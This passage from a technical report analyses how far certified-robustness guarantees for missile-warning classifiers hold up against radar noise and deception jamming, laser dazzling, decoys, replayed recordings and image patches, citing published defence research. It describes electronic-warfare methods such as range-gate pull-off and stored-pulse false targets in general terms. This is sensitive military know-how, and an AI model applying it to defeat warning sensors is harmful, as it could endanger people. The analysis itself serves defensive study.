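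The classifier can, however, work on a filtered signal instead of the raw one. Many radars send a long pulse whose frequency sweeps across a band, then correlate the returned signal with a copy of that pulse. This operation, called a matched filter, concentrates the echo's energy in one range cell (a short interval of distance), while noise stays spread out because it is unrelated to the pulse. TU Berlin's *Matched Filtering and Pulse Compression* gives the gain as the pulse's duration multiplied by its bandwidth. A one-millisecond pulse that sweeps one megahertz therefore has a gain of 1,000, or 30 dB.

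In the cell that holds the echo, the +20 dB jammer is then at −10 dB. That is still about three times the certified radius, but the certificate now starts to apply at 950 kilometres. The benefit depends on discarding the other cells. The filter concentrates the echo but removes little of the noise within the band, so a classifier that received all 1,000 cells would still receive about as much jamming energy as before, relative to the echo. If the classifier receives only ten cells around the echo, the gain is 20 dB.

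### Deception jamming

To make its copies, a deception jammer usually samples the radar's pulse and stores it in a digital radio frequency memory. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, write the received signal as a sum:

r(t) = Σ Aᵢ × s(t − τᵢ) × exp(j(2πfᵢt + φᵢ)) + η(t)

Here, s is the radar's own pulse, η is noise, and j is the imaginary unit. The term with i = 0 is the real target, and each other term is a false target with its own strength A, delay τ, frequency shift f and phase φ. Each extra microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to the apparent distance, and the frequency shift sets the apparent speed.

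This change is also additive and has a norm, but pulse compression no longer helps the defender, because a good copy correlates with the radar's pulse as well as a real echo does and the filter strengthens both equally. The table compares the two kinds of jamming for a jammer that reaches +20 dB at 3,000 kilometres and a certified radius of 0.1 of the echo's norm.

| Jamming and input | J/S in the input at 3,000 km | Size relative to the certified radius | Range at which the certificate starts to apply |
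|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, raw signal | +20 dB | 100 times | 30 km |
| Noise, ten cells around the echo | 0 dB | 10 times | 300 km |
| Noise, one cell | −10 dB | 3.2 times | 950 km |
| Coherent copy, any of these inputs | +20 dB | 100 times | 30 km |

Calatrava and colleagues point out that a false target can be weaker than the real echo as long as it exceeds the radar's detection threshold, so a deception jammer doesn't need +20 dB. A copy as strong as the echo changes the input by ten times the certified radius. If the copy appears where there is no real object, it adds a complete echo to what would otherwise be empty background.

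A jammer can also affect which cells reach the classifier. A tracking radar keeps a narrow window, or gate, around the target's expected position. In range-gate pull-off, which USAFA ECE's *Active Deception* describes, the jammer covers the real echo with a stronger copy, gradually increases the copy's delay so that the gate follows it away from the target, and then switches off. A classifier that receives the cells inside the gate then gets an input with no echo and no jamming energy. The change is −s, which is as large as the echo. Radars can resist this by tracking the leading edge of the return, because the real echo arrives before the delayed copy.

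Sources disagree about whether a replayed pulse can be a perfect copy. According to USAFA ECE, it contains small timing and phase errors that a sophisticated receiver can learn to recognise, and a copy of the last pulse won't match the next one if the radar changes it. This account is more believable than the claim in Spriet's (2026) trade article on these jammers that the radar cannot distinguish the fake from the real signal, since sampling and storing a signal always introduces some error.

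A large certified radius would stop a classifier from using those errors, though. Suppose the errors have a thousandth of the echo's energy (−30 dB). The copy then differs from the real echo by 0.032 of the echo's norm. If the classifier's certified radius at the real echo is 0.1 of that norm, the copy lies inside it and must receive the same label. A separate test for jamming could still check for the errors, but it couldn't have a certified radius that large.

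Some attacks on radar classifiers use perturbations with a small norm. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) add a perturbation with a small L-infinity limit to a jamming signal so that a network misidentifies the type of jamming. A certificate could cover this perturbation, but not the jamming signal to which it is added.

### Dazzling

Each pixel of an optical sensor collects electric charge from the light that falls on it, up to a maximum. In their simulation of a camera under laser light, Peng, Gemar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through Flare*, set this maximum at 25,500 electrons and cut off any charge above it. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simplified version is

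reading = min(1, background + plume + laser)

A laser at the saturation threshold saturates one pixel, and a stronger laser saturates more pixels because its spot has a wide, faint edge. Dirt and scratches on the lens scatter some of the light further, creating halos and streaks. Damage to silicon sensors typically begins at a million to a billion times the saturation threshold, so a wide range of laser powers can dazzle a sensor without lasting harm. Infrared warning sensors may use other materials with different limits.

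Unlike a jamming signal, a dazzling laser can change the input only by a limited amount, because saturating a dark pixel changes it by 1 however powerful the laser is. The L2 radius of 1.16 from the smoothing example, which used a 32-by-32 patch, covers one such pixel but not two, which give a change of about 1.41. Saturating 100 dark pixels gives an L2 change of 10, and saturating a whole dark patch gives 32. An L-infinity radius of 0.1 doesn't cover any of these cases, because each saturated pixel changes by 1.

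A certificate isn't much use even when the change is within the certified radius. Suppose a distant plume adds 0.2 to one pixel on a background of 0, and the laser saturates only that pixel, so it reads 1 with or without the plume. The dazzled patch is a distance of 1 from the quiet patch and 0.8 from the launch patch. If the dazzled patch had a certified radius of 1.16, the classifier would have to give all three patches the same label, so it would mislabel either the quiet patch or the launch patch.

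Software can fill in the saturated area, but only with an estimate of what was there. Peng and colleagues combine a neural network that does this with a thin optical element at the front of the camera, which weakens the laser before it reaches the pixels while letting most of the scene through. The combination handles simulated visible-light lasers at up to a million times the saturation threshold. The optical element preserves real information because it acts before the pixels saturate, while the network fills gaps based on what it learned from ordinary images. Since launches are rare, a network trained on typical infrared scenes would tend to fill the gap with background.

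### Decoys and replay

A decoy misleads the classifier without interfering with the sensor, which correctly records a real object. In space, light and heavy objects follow the same kind of path, so a classifier can't tell a balloon from a warhead by its trajectory alone. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) describes how the warheads and everything around them coast along ballistic trajectories once the engines stop. For a missile from North Korea to the continental United States, this coasting phase lasts about 20 to 30 minutes. Air resistance begins to slow the objects at an altitude of about 100 kilometres, less than a minute before impact.

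Distinguishing warheads from other objects is difficult even without deliberate deception. A summary by the JASON scientific advisory panel, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists booster stages and fuel tanks among the objects a defence has to separate from warheads. An attacker can add decoys that resemble the warhead, or disguise the warhead as a decoy, for example by putting it inside a balloon.

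A decoy puts an object where there would otherwise be none. Its echo is not an altered version of a warhead's echo, so it isn't clear what to subtract from it to measure the perturbation. If the classifier mistakes the decoy for a warhead, that wrong answer can still be certified as robust.

The same problem arises outside missile warning. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examined the rules that researchers set for attackers. In well over fifty papers, the attacker received a randomly chosen input and could change it only by a small amount, measured by an Lp norm. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would need the changed input to look the same as the original to people. Researchers commonly justified the rules by saying that someone might subtly alter a stop sign to fool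 a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues replied that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works.

The 2018 survey proposed wider sets of rules instead. One lets the attacker present any input that would look real to a person, which fits a good decoy. Another lets the attacker present any input at all, which fits noise jamming, since a jammer reveals its presence and direction. Researchers have since proved certificates for other kinds of change, but Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certificates typically still cover Lp balls and are unlikely to cover even rotations and shifts. They also treat the certified radius as a proxy for how much effort an attack takes and how detectable it is. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but a jammer can accept being detected if it hides a missile.

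In a replay attack, an intruder might replace the current infrared frames with a recording of the same area from a quiet night. The recording may differ greatly from the frames the sensor would have delivered, because clouds and sunlight have changed. If 1,024 pixels each differ by 0.05, the L2 distance is 1.6. The classifier can't measure this distance because it doesn't receive the replaced frames. It correctly labels the recording as a quiet scene, and the certificate for that label can be large.

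No improvement to a classifier can enable it to tell identical inputs apart. Suppose it answers "missile" with probability p when given a particular patch. If the patch is a genuine view of a quiet area, p is the probability of a false alarm. If the patch is a replay that hides a launch, 1 − p is the probability of missing the launch. The two probabilities add up to 1, so a classifier that never gives a false alarm on the genuine patch always misses the launch behind an exact replay of it. The same reasoning applies to a saturated pixel and to a perfect decoy. To distinguish identical inputs, a system needs information from outside them, such as proof of when the sensor recorded the data or a reading from another sensor.

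### The largest possible radius

When the inputs differ, the distance between them limits how large the certified radii can be. This limit holds for any signal, not just the one-pixel plume. Let b be the background and s the signature that a launch adds to it. Suppose the classifier correctly labels b as "no missile" with certified radius r₀ and b + s as "missile" with certified radius r₁.

The straight line from b to b + s has length ‖s‖. If r₀ + r₁ were greater than ‖s‖, some point on that line would lie within r₀ of b and also within r₁ of b + s. The classifier would have to label it both "no missile" and "missile", which is impossible. Therefore

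r₀ + r₁ ≤ ‖s‖

This holds for every norm and proof method. If the two radii are equal, each is at most ‖s‖/2, and a change of that size has a quarter of the signature's energy (−6 dB).

For the jammer at +20 dB, even a perfect certificate with equal radii falls short by 26 dB, a factor of 20 in norm. The certificate would start to apply at 150 kilometres instead of 30. Certificates are more useful against noise after pulse compression. With one cell, the jamming averages −10 dB, which a near-perfect certificate could cover most of the time. Noise fluctuates, and if it is Gaussian, its power in a single cell exceeds a quarter of the echo's about 8 percent of the time. No certificate for an empty background can be large enough to cover a coherent copy as strong as the echo, because adding the copy produces the input that the classifier has to label "missile".

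The designer can divide the available distance unequally. The radius r₀ protects a quiet scene from an attacker who wants to cause a false alarm, and r₁ protects a launch from one who wants to hide it. Enlarging one reduces the room for the other:

| r₀ and r₁, as shares of ‖s‖ | Largest false signal that provably causes no alarm | Largest interference that provably doesn't hide the launch |
|---|---|---|
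| 0.5 and 0.5 | −6 dB | −6 dB |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −3.1 dB | −10.5 dB |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.9 dB | −20 dB |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | −20 dB | −0.9 dB |

The choice depends on which mistake is worse. A false alarm in a crisis could contribute to a nuclear launch, while a missed launch could use up most of the time available for a decision. A certificate lets a designer state in decibels how much protection there is against each mistake, but it can't remove the conflict between them.

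The faintest launch that the classifier must recognise limits the background's radius, r₀. If signatures range from 0.2 to 1, then r₀ is less than 0.2, even though most launches are much brighter. Making the classifier more sensitive to faint plumes therefore reduces its protection against false signals. A bright launch could have a radius of 0.8 or more if the background were the only alternative, but other harmless events may be closer to it. If a forest fire produces a patch 0.3 away from the launch patch, their radii add up to at most 0.3.

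An attacker who uses decoys has some control over the distance between the input from a warhead, w, and the input from a decoy, c. In ordinary image recognition, the objects in one class aren't designed to look like those in another. If the classifier gives w and c different labels, their certified radii can add up to at most ‖w − c‖. A better decoy reduces that distance and so lowers this limit.

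A designer can gain up to 6 dB by letting the classifier answer "unsure", but the guarantee becomes weaker. A change within the radius still cannot turn "missile" into "no missile" or the reverse, but it may turn either into "unsure". Inputs between b and b + s can now belong to both protected areas, because "unsure" is acceptable in each. Both radii can therefore approach ‖s‖, less a small margin around b and b + s where the classifier must still give a definite answer despite ordinary noise. However, an attacker can force an "unsure" answer with less energy, and a person then has to resolve it.

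### Certificates that cover real differences

A classifier can have certificates that exceed the separation limit if it gets some inputs wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed how this happens with MNIST's handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They tested a network that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, which had a certified accuracy of 87 percent at an L-infinity radius of 0.4, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

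Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within that limit that turn one digit into another, rather than changes that fool the network. For each of 100 test images, a program found a similar image of a different digit and altered the original to resemble it as closely as the limit allowed. One author also altered 50 images by hand in a simple editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. At least 70 percent of them agreed on a new digit for 37 percent of the automated images and 88 percent of the handmade ones.

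The network rarely changed its answer. On the automated images, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time and matched the human labels 63 percent of the time. On the handmade images, it matched the human labels only 12 percent of the time. A network that always repeated the original label would get about the same results. The proof was mathematically correct, as Tramèr and colleagues note, but it guaranteed the same answer across a region that contained different digits.

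Other robust networks had the same weakness. On automatically produced images that people labeled differently from the originals, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 to 27 percent for five networks built or trained to resist small changes. In a separate test, networks trained to resist larger changes agreed with the new labels less often.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because the test set contains few images between the classes. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so a network can separate them by a wide margin with simple rules that ignore details that matter to a person. The same could happen in missile warning if developers trained a classifier mostly on bright simulated launches and quiet backgrounds. The classifier could reach high certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3 but still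 label every plume with a brightness of 0.2 as background and certify those wrong labels. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem in Tramèr and colleagues' tests, but the networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

How much this applies to larger pictures depends on the object's size. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. The radii in the smoothing results are only 1 to 3, so certificates for photographs of large objects are unlikely to reach this limit soon. A small object can disappear with a small L2 change, as Tramèr and colleagues also point out, and the one-pixel plume is an extreme case.

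The human labels are a weaker standard in missile warning than for digits. People's reading of a digit determines what it is, but whether a launch happened is a fact that an operator looking at a faint plume may get wrong. The separation limit still holds because it doesn't depend on human judgement.

### More frames, better features and more sensors

Collecting more frames allows larger radii, but it does not raise the limit in decibels for a jammer or laser that operates throughout those frames. If a plume adds the same brightness to each of n frames, the norm of its signature grows by a factor of √n, so ten frames allow radii about 3.2 times as large. The norm of the interference grows by the same factor, so equal radii still cannot exceed −6 dB.

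Extra frames help against an attack that lasts for only one frame, or against noise that varies randomly. Averaging ten frames reduces random noise by 10 dB relative to a steady plume, but it does not weaken a false plume that is just as steady. Collecting the frames also takes time.

Better features are a more promising response. A feature is anything the system calculates from the raw data before classifying it, such as the output of a filter. In *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) work out how filtering radio signals affects a certificate. If a filter has a Lipschitz constant of L and the smoothed classifier after it has a certified radius of R, the whole system has a certified radius of R/L in the raw signal. A filter with L = 1 leaves the radius unchanged, and scaling up the filter's output does not increase it, as in a Lipschitz network.

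A system that filters and then classifies is still a classifier of the raw signal, so the separation limit applies to it. But a filter can make some changes harmless at any strength. If it removes high frequencies completely, an attacker can add any amount of energy at those frequencies without changing the output. The protected region then extends beyond a ball, and the limit on the radii depends on how much of the signature remains after filtering. Pulse compression followed by selecting a few cells is one such filter.

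Filtering helps more when the attack's frequencies differ from the signal's. Zhang and colleagues studied classifiers that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. They found that the energy of clean signals was mostly at low frequencies, while the energy of two standard attacks was spread widely across frequencies. Training on filtered signals raised accuracy under those attacks by about 20 percent on average. Yet averaged over the 11 signal types, the filter reduced the attack's energy by 2.5 dB and the signal's by 1.9 dB, so the signal gained only about 0.6 dB relative to the attack. For one type, single-sideband AM, the filter removed 9.8 dB of the signal and 3.0 dB of the attack.

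These attacks were also weak compared with jamming. After filtering, their energy was about 15.6 dB below the signal's, or roughly 1/36 of it. An attacker who knows about the filter can put energy in the same frequencies as the signal, and a coherent copy of the signal does this automatically.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure to replace the Lp norm and fully avoid the problem is as hard as classification itself. Such a measure would place every input closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class, so anyone who had it could classify a new input by finding its nearest labelled example. A designer can still make partial improvements, such as using a distance that ignores small shifts, which removes one known source of harmless change.

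Adding sensors helps more if the attacker can't deceive all of them. Suppose each sensor receives a launch signature of norm 1, after scaling to make the sensors' units comparable. With two sensors, the combined signature has a norm of √2, or about 1.41, so equal radii can be at most half that, or 0.71. Erasing the signature from one sensor is a change of 1, which is outside both radii. The other sensor still has the complete signature, but an L2 certificate with equal radii can't guarantee that the classifier will use it.

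With n sensors, the largest equal radius is √n/2. This exceeds 1 only with at least five sensors, and even then the guarantee holds only if the attacker does no more than erase one signature. A strong jammer can change a single sensor's input by 10 or 100. A majority vote among three classifiers, one per sensor, is right whatever happens to one sensor, as long as the other two classifiers are correct, because each classifier gets one vote however large the change to its input.

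## Certificates for transformed or partly blinded sensor data

The majority vote among three sensors tolerates any change to one of them, so the set of inputs for which it is safe isn't a ball. Researchers have also proved certificates for other sets that describe what an attacker does instead of how large the change is. Such a certificate is useful against spoofing only if four things hold:

- There is a mathematical description of the set, so that a proof can deal with every input in it.
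- The set has a bound, such as a largest angle or a largest number of blinded pixels.
- The true answer is the same throughout the set.
- There is good reason to think that the attacker can't exceed the bound.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) describes an object detector that resists a patch of altered pixels without knowing the patch's size, shape or position. To certify the detector, Xiang and colleagues still had to assume a patch size, because no proof can cover an attacker with unlimited abilities.

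If the true answer changes within the set, a certificate guarantees a wrong answer for some inputs, as it did with the altered MNIST digits. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the field needs a more principled way to choose its bounds. The separation limit for balls, r₀ + r₁ ≤ ‖s‖, has a counterpart for sets of any shape. If the set around a launch and the set around a quiet scene share even one input, a classifier that labels both scenes correctly can't have certificates for both sets.

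Evidence that the attacker will stay within the bound has to come from physics or engineering, for instance from a camera mount that can't turn more than two degrees.

### Rotation, shift, delay and gain

Some changes are large in L2 norm but take only one or two numbers to describe. The phase of a radar echo, for example, depends on the exact distance to the target. At a wavelength of ten centimetres, a target that moves 2.5 centimetres further away lengthens the round trip by half a wavelength, which reverses the sign of every sample in the echo. This change has an L2 norm of twice the echo's norm, or four times the largest radius that two equal certificates can have, even though the target is the same and has barely moved.

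A certifier can solve this problem by testing a grid of 360 phases, one degree apart. Every phase is within half a degree of a grid point, and a half-degree shift changes the echo by only 0.009 of its norm. If the classifier gives the same label at all 360 grid points and has an L2 certificate of that radius at each, the certificates together cover every phase.

Huang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *COMMIT*, apply this idea to detectors that look for a car ahead using a camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. The attacker can turn the car ahead by up to 30 degrees, or place it anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away. These detectors output a confidence between 0 and 1 as well as a label, so the method smooths the confidence by taking its median over many noisy copies of the data. For rotation, it works as follows:

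1. Divide the range from −30 to 30 degrees into 600 intervals of 0.1 degrees.
2. For each interval, run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the simulated scene. The noise has standard deviation σx in the image and σp in the point cloud.
3. Find the largest L2 distance by which the data at any angle can differ from the data at the nearest grid angle. Call it Mx for the image and Mp for the point cloud.
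4. Calculate how far the guarantee has to fall back from the median to allow for these gaps.
5. Take the lowest confidence at that percentile across the grid.

The formula for the fallback is

q′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − √(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²))

Here q is the percentile that the detector reports (0.5 for the median), and Φ, the inverse of Φ⁻¹, converts a number of standard deviations back into a share of the normal curve. If Mx/σx is 0.6 and Mp/σp is 0.8, the square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, q′ = Φ(−1), or about 0.16. The median confidence at any angle in the range is therefore at least as high as the 16th percentile at the worst grid angle. If that percentile is 0.8 or more, the detector reports the car with confidence of at least 0.8 at every angle in the range, including untested ones. A grid fine enough to halve both ratios raises q′ to about 0.31, but takes about twice as many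 runs.

To calculate Mx and Mp, the method measures only the distances between neighbouring grid angles. It assumes, without proof, that no two angles within an interval give data further apart than the interval's two ends do. Huang and colleagues write in the appendix to their 2024 preprint that this is hard to prove, but it held when they plotted the distances for randomly chosen pairs of angles. The method's sampling adds a further chance of error, since they set the overall confidence at 95 percent.

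The tests covered five detectors in a driving simulator, with 62 scenarios for rotation and 62 for distance. In the table, a detection is confident if its confidence is at least 0.8, and a predicted 3D box is accurate if its overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined volume. Without an attack, every detector met both thresholds in all scenarios.

| Detector | Sensors | Certified confident detection, up to 25° | Certified accurate box, up to 25° | Certified confident detection, 10–15 m | Certified accurate box, 10–15 m |
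|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 47 of 62 | 0 | 17 of 62 | 0 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 31 of 62 | 42 of 62 | 38 of 62 | 30 of 62 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 62 of 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 62 of 62 | 0 | 53 of 62 | 0 |

For confident detection under rotation, the best fusion detectors are certified in 15 more scenarios than the camera alone, a gain of 24 percentage points. (The paper's abstract and introduction give other figures for the gains from fusion, which don't agree with each other.) But a second sensor doesn't always help. CLOCs has fewer certified detections under rotation than the camera alone. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, lidar alone has a certified accurate box in all 62 scenarios, compared with 43 for CLOCs. FocalsConv has a certified detection in every scenario when the car turns and in none when the distance varies over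 the full five metres. Huang and colleagues suggest that FocalsConv relies heavily on the image and that a change of distance affects both sensors at once. A warning system that fuses infrared and radar data would need its own test for each kind of change.

Several changes in warning data would suit a grid. A pointing error in a satellite's telescope shifts the whole image by a fraction of a pixel. A change in a detector's gain multiplies every reading by the same number. For radar, the candidates are gain, phase, delay and the frequency shift caused by a target's speed. A certifier can apply all of these directly to the received data. The rotation of a tumbling warhead is harder, because calculating its echo from a new angle requires a model of the warhead. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by certifying known scenes in a simulator before deployment.

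The true answer must also stay the same across each parameter's range. Halving the gain leaves a plume in the image, but reducing it to zero removes the plume, so a gain certificate for "missile" needs a lower limit that keeps the faintest plume above the noise.

Most of these changes occur naturally, and a spoofer isn't restricted to them. In the formula from Calatrava and colleagues, each false target has a strength, a delay, a frequency shift and a phase. With 50 values for each, the grid has 6.25 million points for one false target and 39 trillion for two. The grid is even larger for a jammer that can transmit any waveform. If the radar data consist of 1,000 samples, each with a strength and a phase, the attacker chooses 2,000 numbers, and even two values for each would give 2^2,000 grid points.

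Even with a faster computer, the classifier would still have to label a convincing false echo "missile", so a grid could at best certify that one or two extra false targets don't hide a real one.

### Certificates for a blinded region

Patch certificates cover attacks that can change pixels by any amount, but only within a region of limited size. Such attacks resemble partial dazzling.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, obtain a certificate against patch attacks by voting. Their classifier receives a vertical band of the image s columns wide, with everything else blanked out, and votes for a class or abstains. It does this for a band starting at every column (bands that run off the right edge continue on the left), and the class with the most votes is the final prediction.

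A patch m columns wide can affect only the bands that touch it. The leftmost of these ends on the patch's first column, and the rightmost starts on its last column, which makes m + s − 1 bands. In the worst case, the attacker takes every one of those votes from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. Each such vote reduces the winner's lead by two, so the answer is safe if the lead is greater than

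2 × (m + s − 1)

For m = 10 and s = 4, the patch touches 13 bands, so the winning class must lead by more than 26 votes. (A lead of exactly 26 is enough if the tie-breaking rule favours the winner.) With two classes and no abstentions, the winner needs 30 of 32 votes in an image 32 columns wide, and 142 of 256 in an image 256 columns wide. The proof doesn't rely on random sampling, because there are few enough bands to classify every one. It also covers changes over the full height of the ten columns, since each band contains whole columns.

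Levine and Feizi reached a certified accuracy of 57.6 percent on CIFAR-10 against patches of 5 by 5 pixels. On ImageNet, against patches of 42 by 42 pixels, they reached 13.9 percent, and accuracy without an attack was only 44.6 percent.

The proof does not cover an image in which the attack has spread beyond the patch. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) makes this criticism about medical images, where faults may be irregular, overlap or appear in several places. It also applies to dazzling, which produces halos and streaks around the spot. The attacker also controls the spot's width by choosing the laser's power, so a ten-column bound is believable only if something in the sensor, such as the optical element that Peng and colleagues use, keeps the spot that narrow.

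### Images that may already contain a patch

Patch certificates usually start from a clean image and guarantee that its label will not change if a patch is added later. A warning centre may instead receive an image that has already been attacked, and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei et al., 2026) addresses this case.

Their method masks one square of the image at a time. The squares overlap enough that any patch of the certified size falls entirely inside at least one of them, and an attacker whose patch is covered has no influence on the result. If the label stays the same under every combination of three masks, the method treats the image as clean and certifies the label. Otherwise it looks for a single mask after which any three further masks leave the label unchanged. That mask has presumably removed a patch, so the method returns and certifies the label that the classifier gives with the mask in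 place.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures, each 224 pixels wide, and compared the result with PatchCURE, the best earlier method based on masks.

| Share of the 500 attacked pictures | Patch of 16 × 16 pixels | Patch of 32 × 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier: correct | 14.6% | 0% |
| PatchCURE: correct | 67.6% | 62.2% |
| PatchCURE: correct and certified | 12.8% | 0% |
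| MRCert: correct | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| MRCert: correct and certified | 44.2% | 24.8% |

PatchCURE recovers more correct labels but can't certify any picture on which the attack worked, because the attacked picture and its masked copies get different labels. Its 12.8 percent therefore consists of pictures on which the attack failed. Among pictures that fooled the ordinary classifier, MRCert returned a correct, certified label for 35.1 percent with the smaller patch and 24.8 percent with the larger. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, or about 2.4 seconds per picture, which would fit into a warning timeline.

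MRCert's guarantee assumes that every input is either clean or contains one patch within the size limit. The method cannot confirm this from the image, so an image with a larger patch could receive a false certificate. As with any certificate, the certified label can also be wrong. MRCert correctly labels about 81 percent of clean ImageNet images.

A launch lasts for many frames, so a warning system has to make one decision after another. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies whole runs of a robot that chooses its movements using one external camera and one on its wrist. The patch can move between decisions and can appear in both views, as long as it stays within the certified size in each. For masks M pixels wide, placed every s pixels, the largest patch that always fits under one mask is M − s + 1 pixels wide, so masks of 75 pixels placed every 38 pixels cover patches up to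 38 pixels wide.

Robot control models output movements as continuous numbers, so they rarely produce exactly the same movement for differently masked copies of an image. Lu and colleagues therefore certify that the robot's movement is within a set tolerance of one calculated with the patch erased. They certify a run only if every decision in it passes. In simulated patch attacks, four robot control models completed between 83.5 and 94 percent of their tasks with the defence, and between 61.75 and 94 percent with a certificate for the whole run. Both rates fell when the certificate had to cover a larger patch.

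The real robot did worse. It succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch and four of ten with one. The defence raised the number of successes with a patch to six, three of them certified. Ten trials are too few to give a precise rate. Lu and colleagues also chose a tolerance so strict that as many as half of all clean runs received no certificate, and loosening it would weaken the guarantee. Longer sequences are even less likely to be certified. If each of ten frames passes 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, every frame passes in only about 60 percent of sequences.

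### Targets smaller than the patch

In most of these tests, the object is much larger than the patch. In missile warning, the object is often smaller. Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues (2026), in *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection*, list early-warning systems among the uses of their field. They give the usual definition of a small target as one that covers less than 9 by 9 pixels, and note that it can be a single pixel. It typically has no recognisable shape or texture. MRCert's smaller patch, at 16 by 16 pixels, would completely cover any such target.

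If a plume fits inside the certified patch, the launch image and the matching quiet image differ only within that patch. An attacker can turn the launch image into the quiet one by painting background over the plume, or the quiet image into the launch image by painting in a plume. A patch certificate for either image would guarantee that the classifier gives both the same label, so a classifier that labels both correctly can't have a certificate for either, whatever the method of proof.

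Band voting has difficulty with small plumes even when the patch is smaller than the plume. With bands four columns wide, a one-pixel plume appears in only four of the 32 bands. If the other 28 vote for what they contain, "no missile" wins even without an attack. Suppose instead that bands without a plume abstain. A plume t columns wide then gets t + s − 1 votes, and this exceeds 2 × (m + s − 1) only if

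t > 2m + s − 1

With s = 4, the plume would have to be at least 24 columns wide to withstand a patch ten columns wide. With single-column bands, a plume eight columns wide can withstand a patch of three columns, and a plume of one or two columns can't withstand any patch. No other method can do much better, because an attacker whose patch is at least half as wide as the plume can turn both the launch image and the quiet one into the same image of a half-erased plume.

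A designer can relax this limit by giving up protection against false alarms. ObjectSeeker splits the image in two along each of several horizontal and vertical lines, runs an ordinary detector on each part, and keeps any object it finds in at least one part. A patch next to an object can't hide it if some line separates the two and the detector recognises the object in the part without the patch. However, a patch can still create a false object in the part that contains it, and Xiang and colleagues certify only against hiding. They also exclude patches that cover the whole object, since the task is then "meaningless" even for a person.

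### More frames and a second view

Engineers already use several frames to find faint targets. According to *A BTR-Based Approach for Detection of Infrared Small Targets* (2025), single-frame methods have trouble telling targets from clutter such as clouds and waves. *Bidirectional Temporal Information Propagation for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) says these methods also do poorly on targets blurred by fast motion.

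Several frames can also restore a patch guarantee, provided the plume moves while the blinded region stays fixed. Suppose a plume crosses ten pixels, one per frame, while an attacker controls four neighbouring pixels on its path throughout. The plume remains visible in the other six. In a quiet scene, the same attacker can draw a false plume across only four pixels. A rule that raises the alarm when a plume appears in at least five pixels of the path is therefore right in both cases. If the attacker controls five pixels, a half-hidden real track and a false one can look identical, so no rule can tell them apart. The guarantee therefore requires the blinded region to cover less than half of the track.

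If the plume needs five seconds to cross each pixel, a ten-pixel track takes 50 seconds of a burn that lasts three to five minutes. The guarantee also fails if the attacker can move the blinded region along with the plume. CertVLA permits a moving patch, but it requires a usable image at every decision, and a patch that covers the whole plume leaves none.

Another option is to count altered frames instead of altered pixels. *MMCert* (2024) presents a certificate that holds when an attacker makes limited changes to two kinds of data at once. The basic element of the input can be a pixel, a 3D point or a complete image frame. Counting frames would suit a laser that blinds the sensor for a few frames, but not one that stays on throughout the burn.

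A second satellite helps because a plume high above the ground appears in a different place from each angle. Suppose a laser at the launch site dazzles two satellites, one to the east and one to the west, each 45 degrees above the horizon. When the missile is 50 kilometres up and 50 kilometres east of the laser, the plume is directly in line with the laser from the eastern satellite, so the laser's bright spot hides it. From the western satellite, the plume appears against the ground 100 kilometres east of the laser. If each pixel covers five kilometres, the plume is 20 pixels from the centre of the spot, so a spot ten pixels across leaves it visible.

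The second view helps little just after launch, when the plume is still close to the laser from every angle. Later in the burn, it helps only if the laser spot stays small in at least one of the two images. A laser strong enough to saturate an entire image leaves no clean pixels for a patch certificate to use.

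## Guarantees when whole sensors are deceived or recordings replayed

If a laser saturates a satellite's entire image, only other sensors can show what is there. Control engineers have studied the same problem since about 2010, because an intruder may take over some of the sensors that monitor a power grid or a factory. They limit how many sensors the attacker controls, but not the size of the false data. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012), for example, lets a false reading take any value. Under this model, a jammer 100 times stronger than a certified radius does no more harm than a weak one, since the defender loses one sensor in either case.

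Collecting more data doesn't remove the need to assume a limit on how many sensors the attacker controls. Suppose three sensors each take ten readings of a target whose position and speed are unknown. That gives 30 readings but 32 unknowns, which are the position, the speed and a possible error chosen by the attacker in each reading. A fourth sensor adds ten readings and ten more possible errors. *Sparsity in control problems*, a survey by Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), therefore calls it "the only practical assumption" that the attacker controls just a few of the sensors.

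### Majorities among sensors

In the simplest case, each of n sensors can on its own determine without error whether there is a missile. The attacker controls what up to q of them report.

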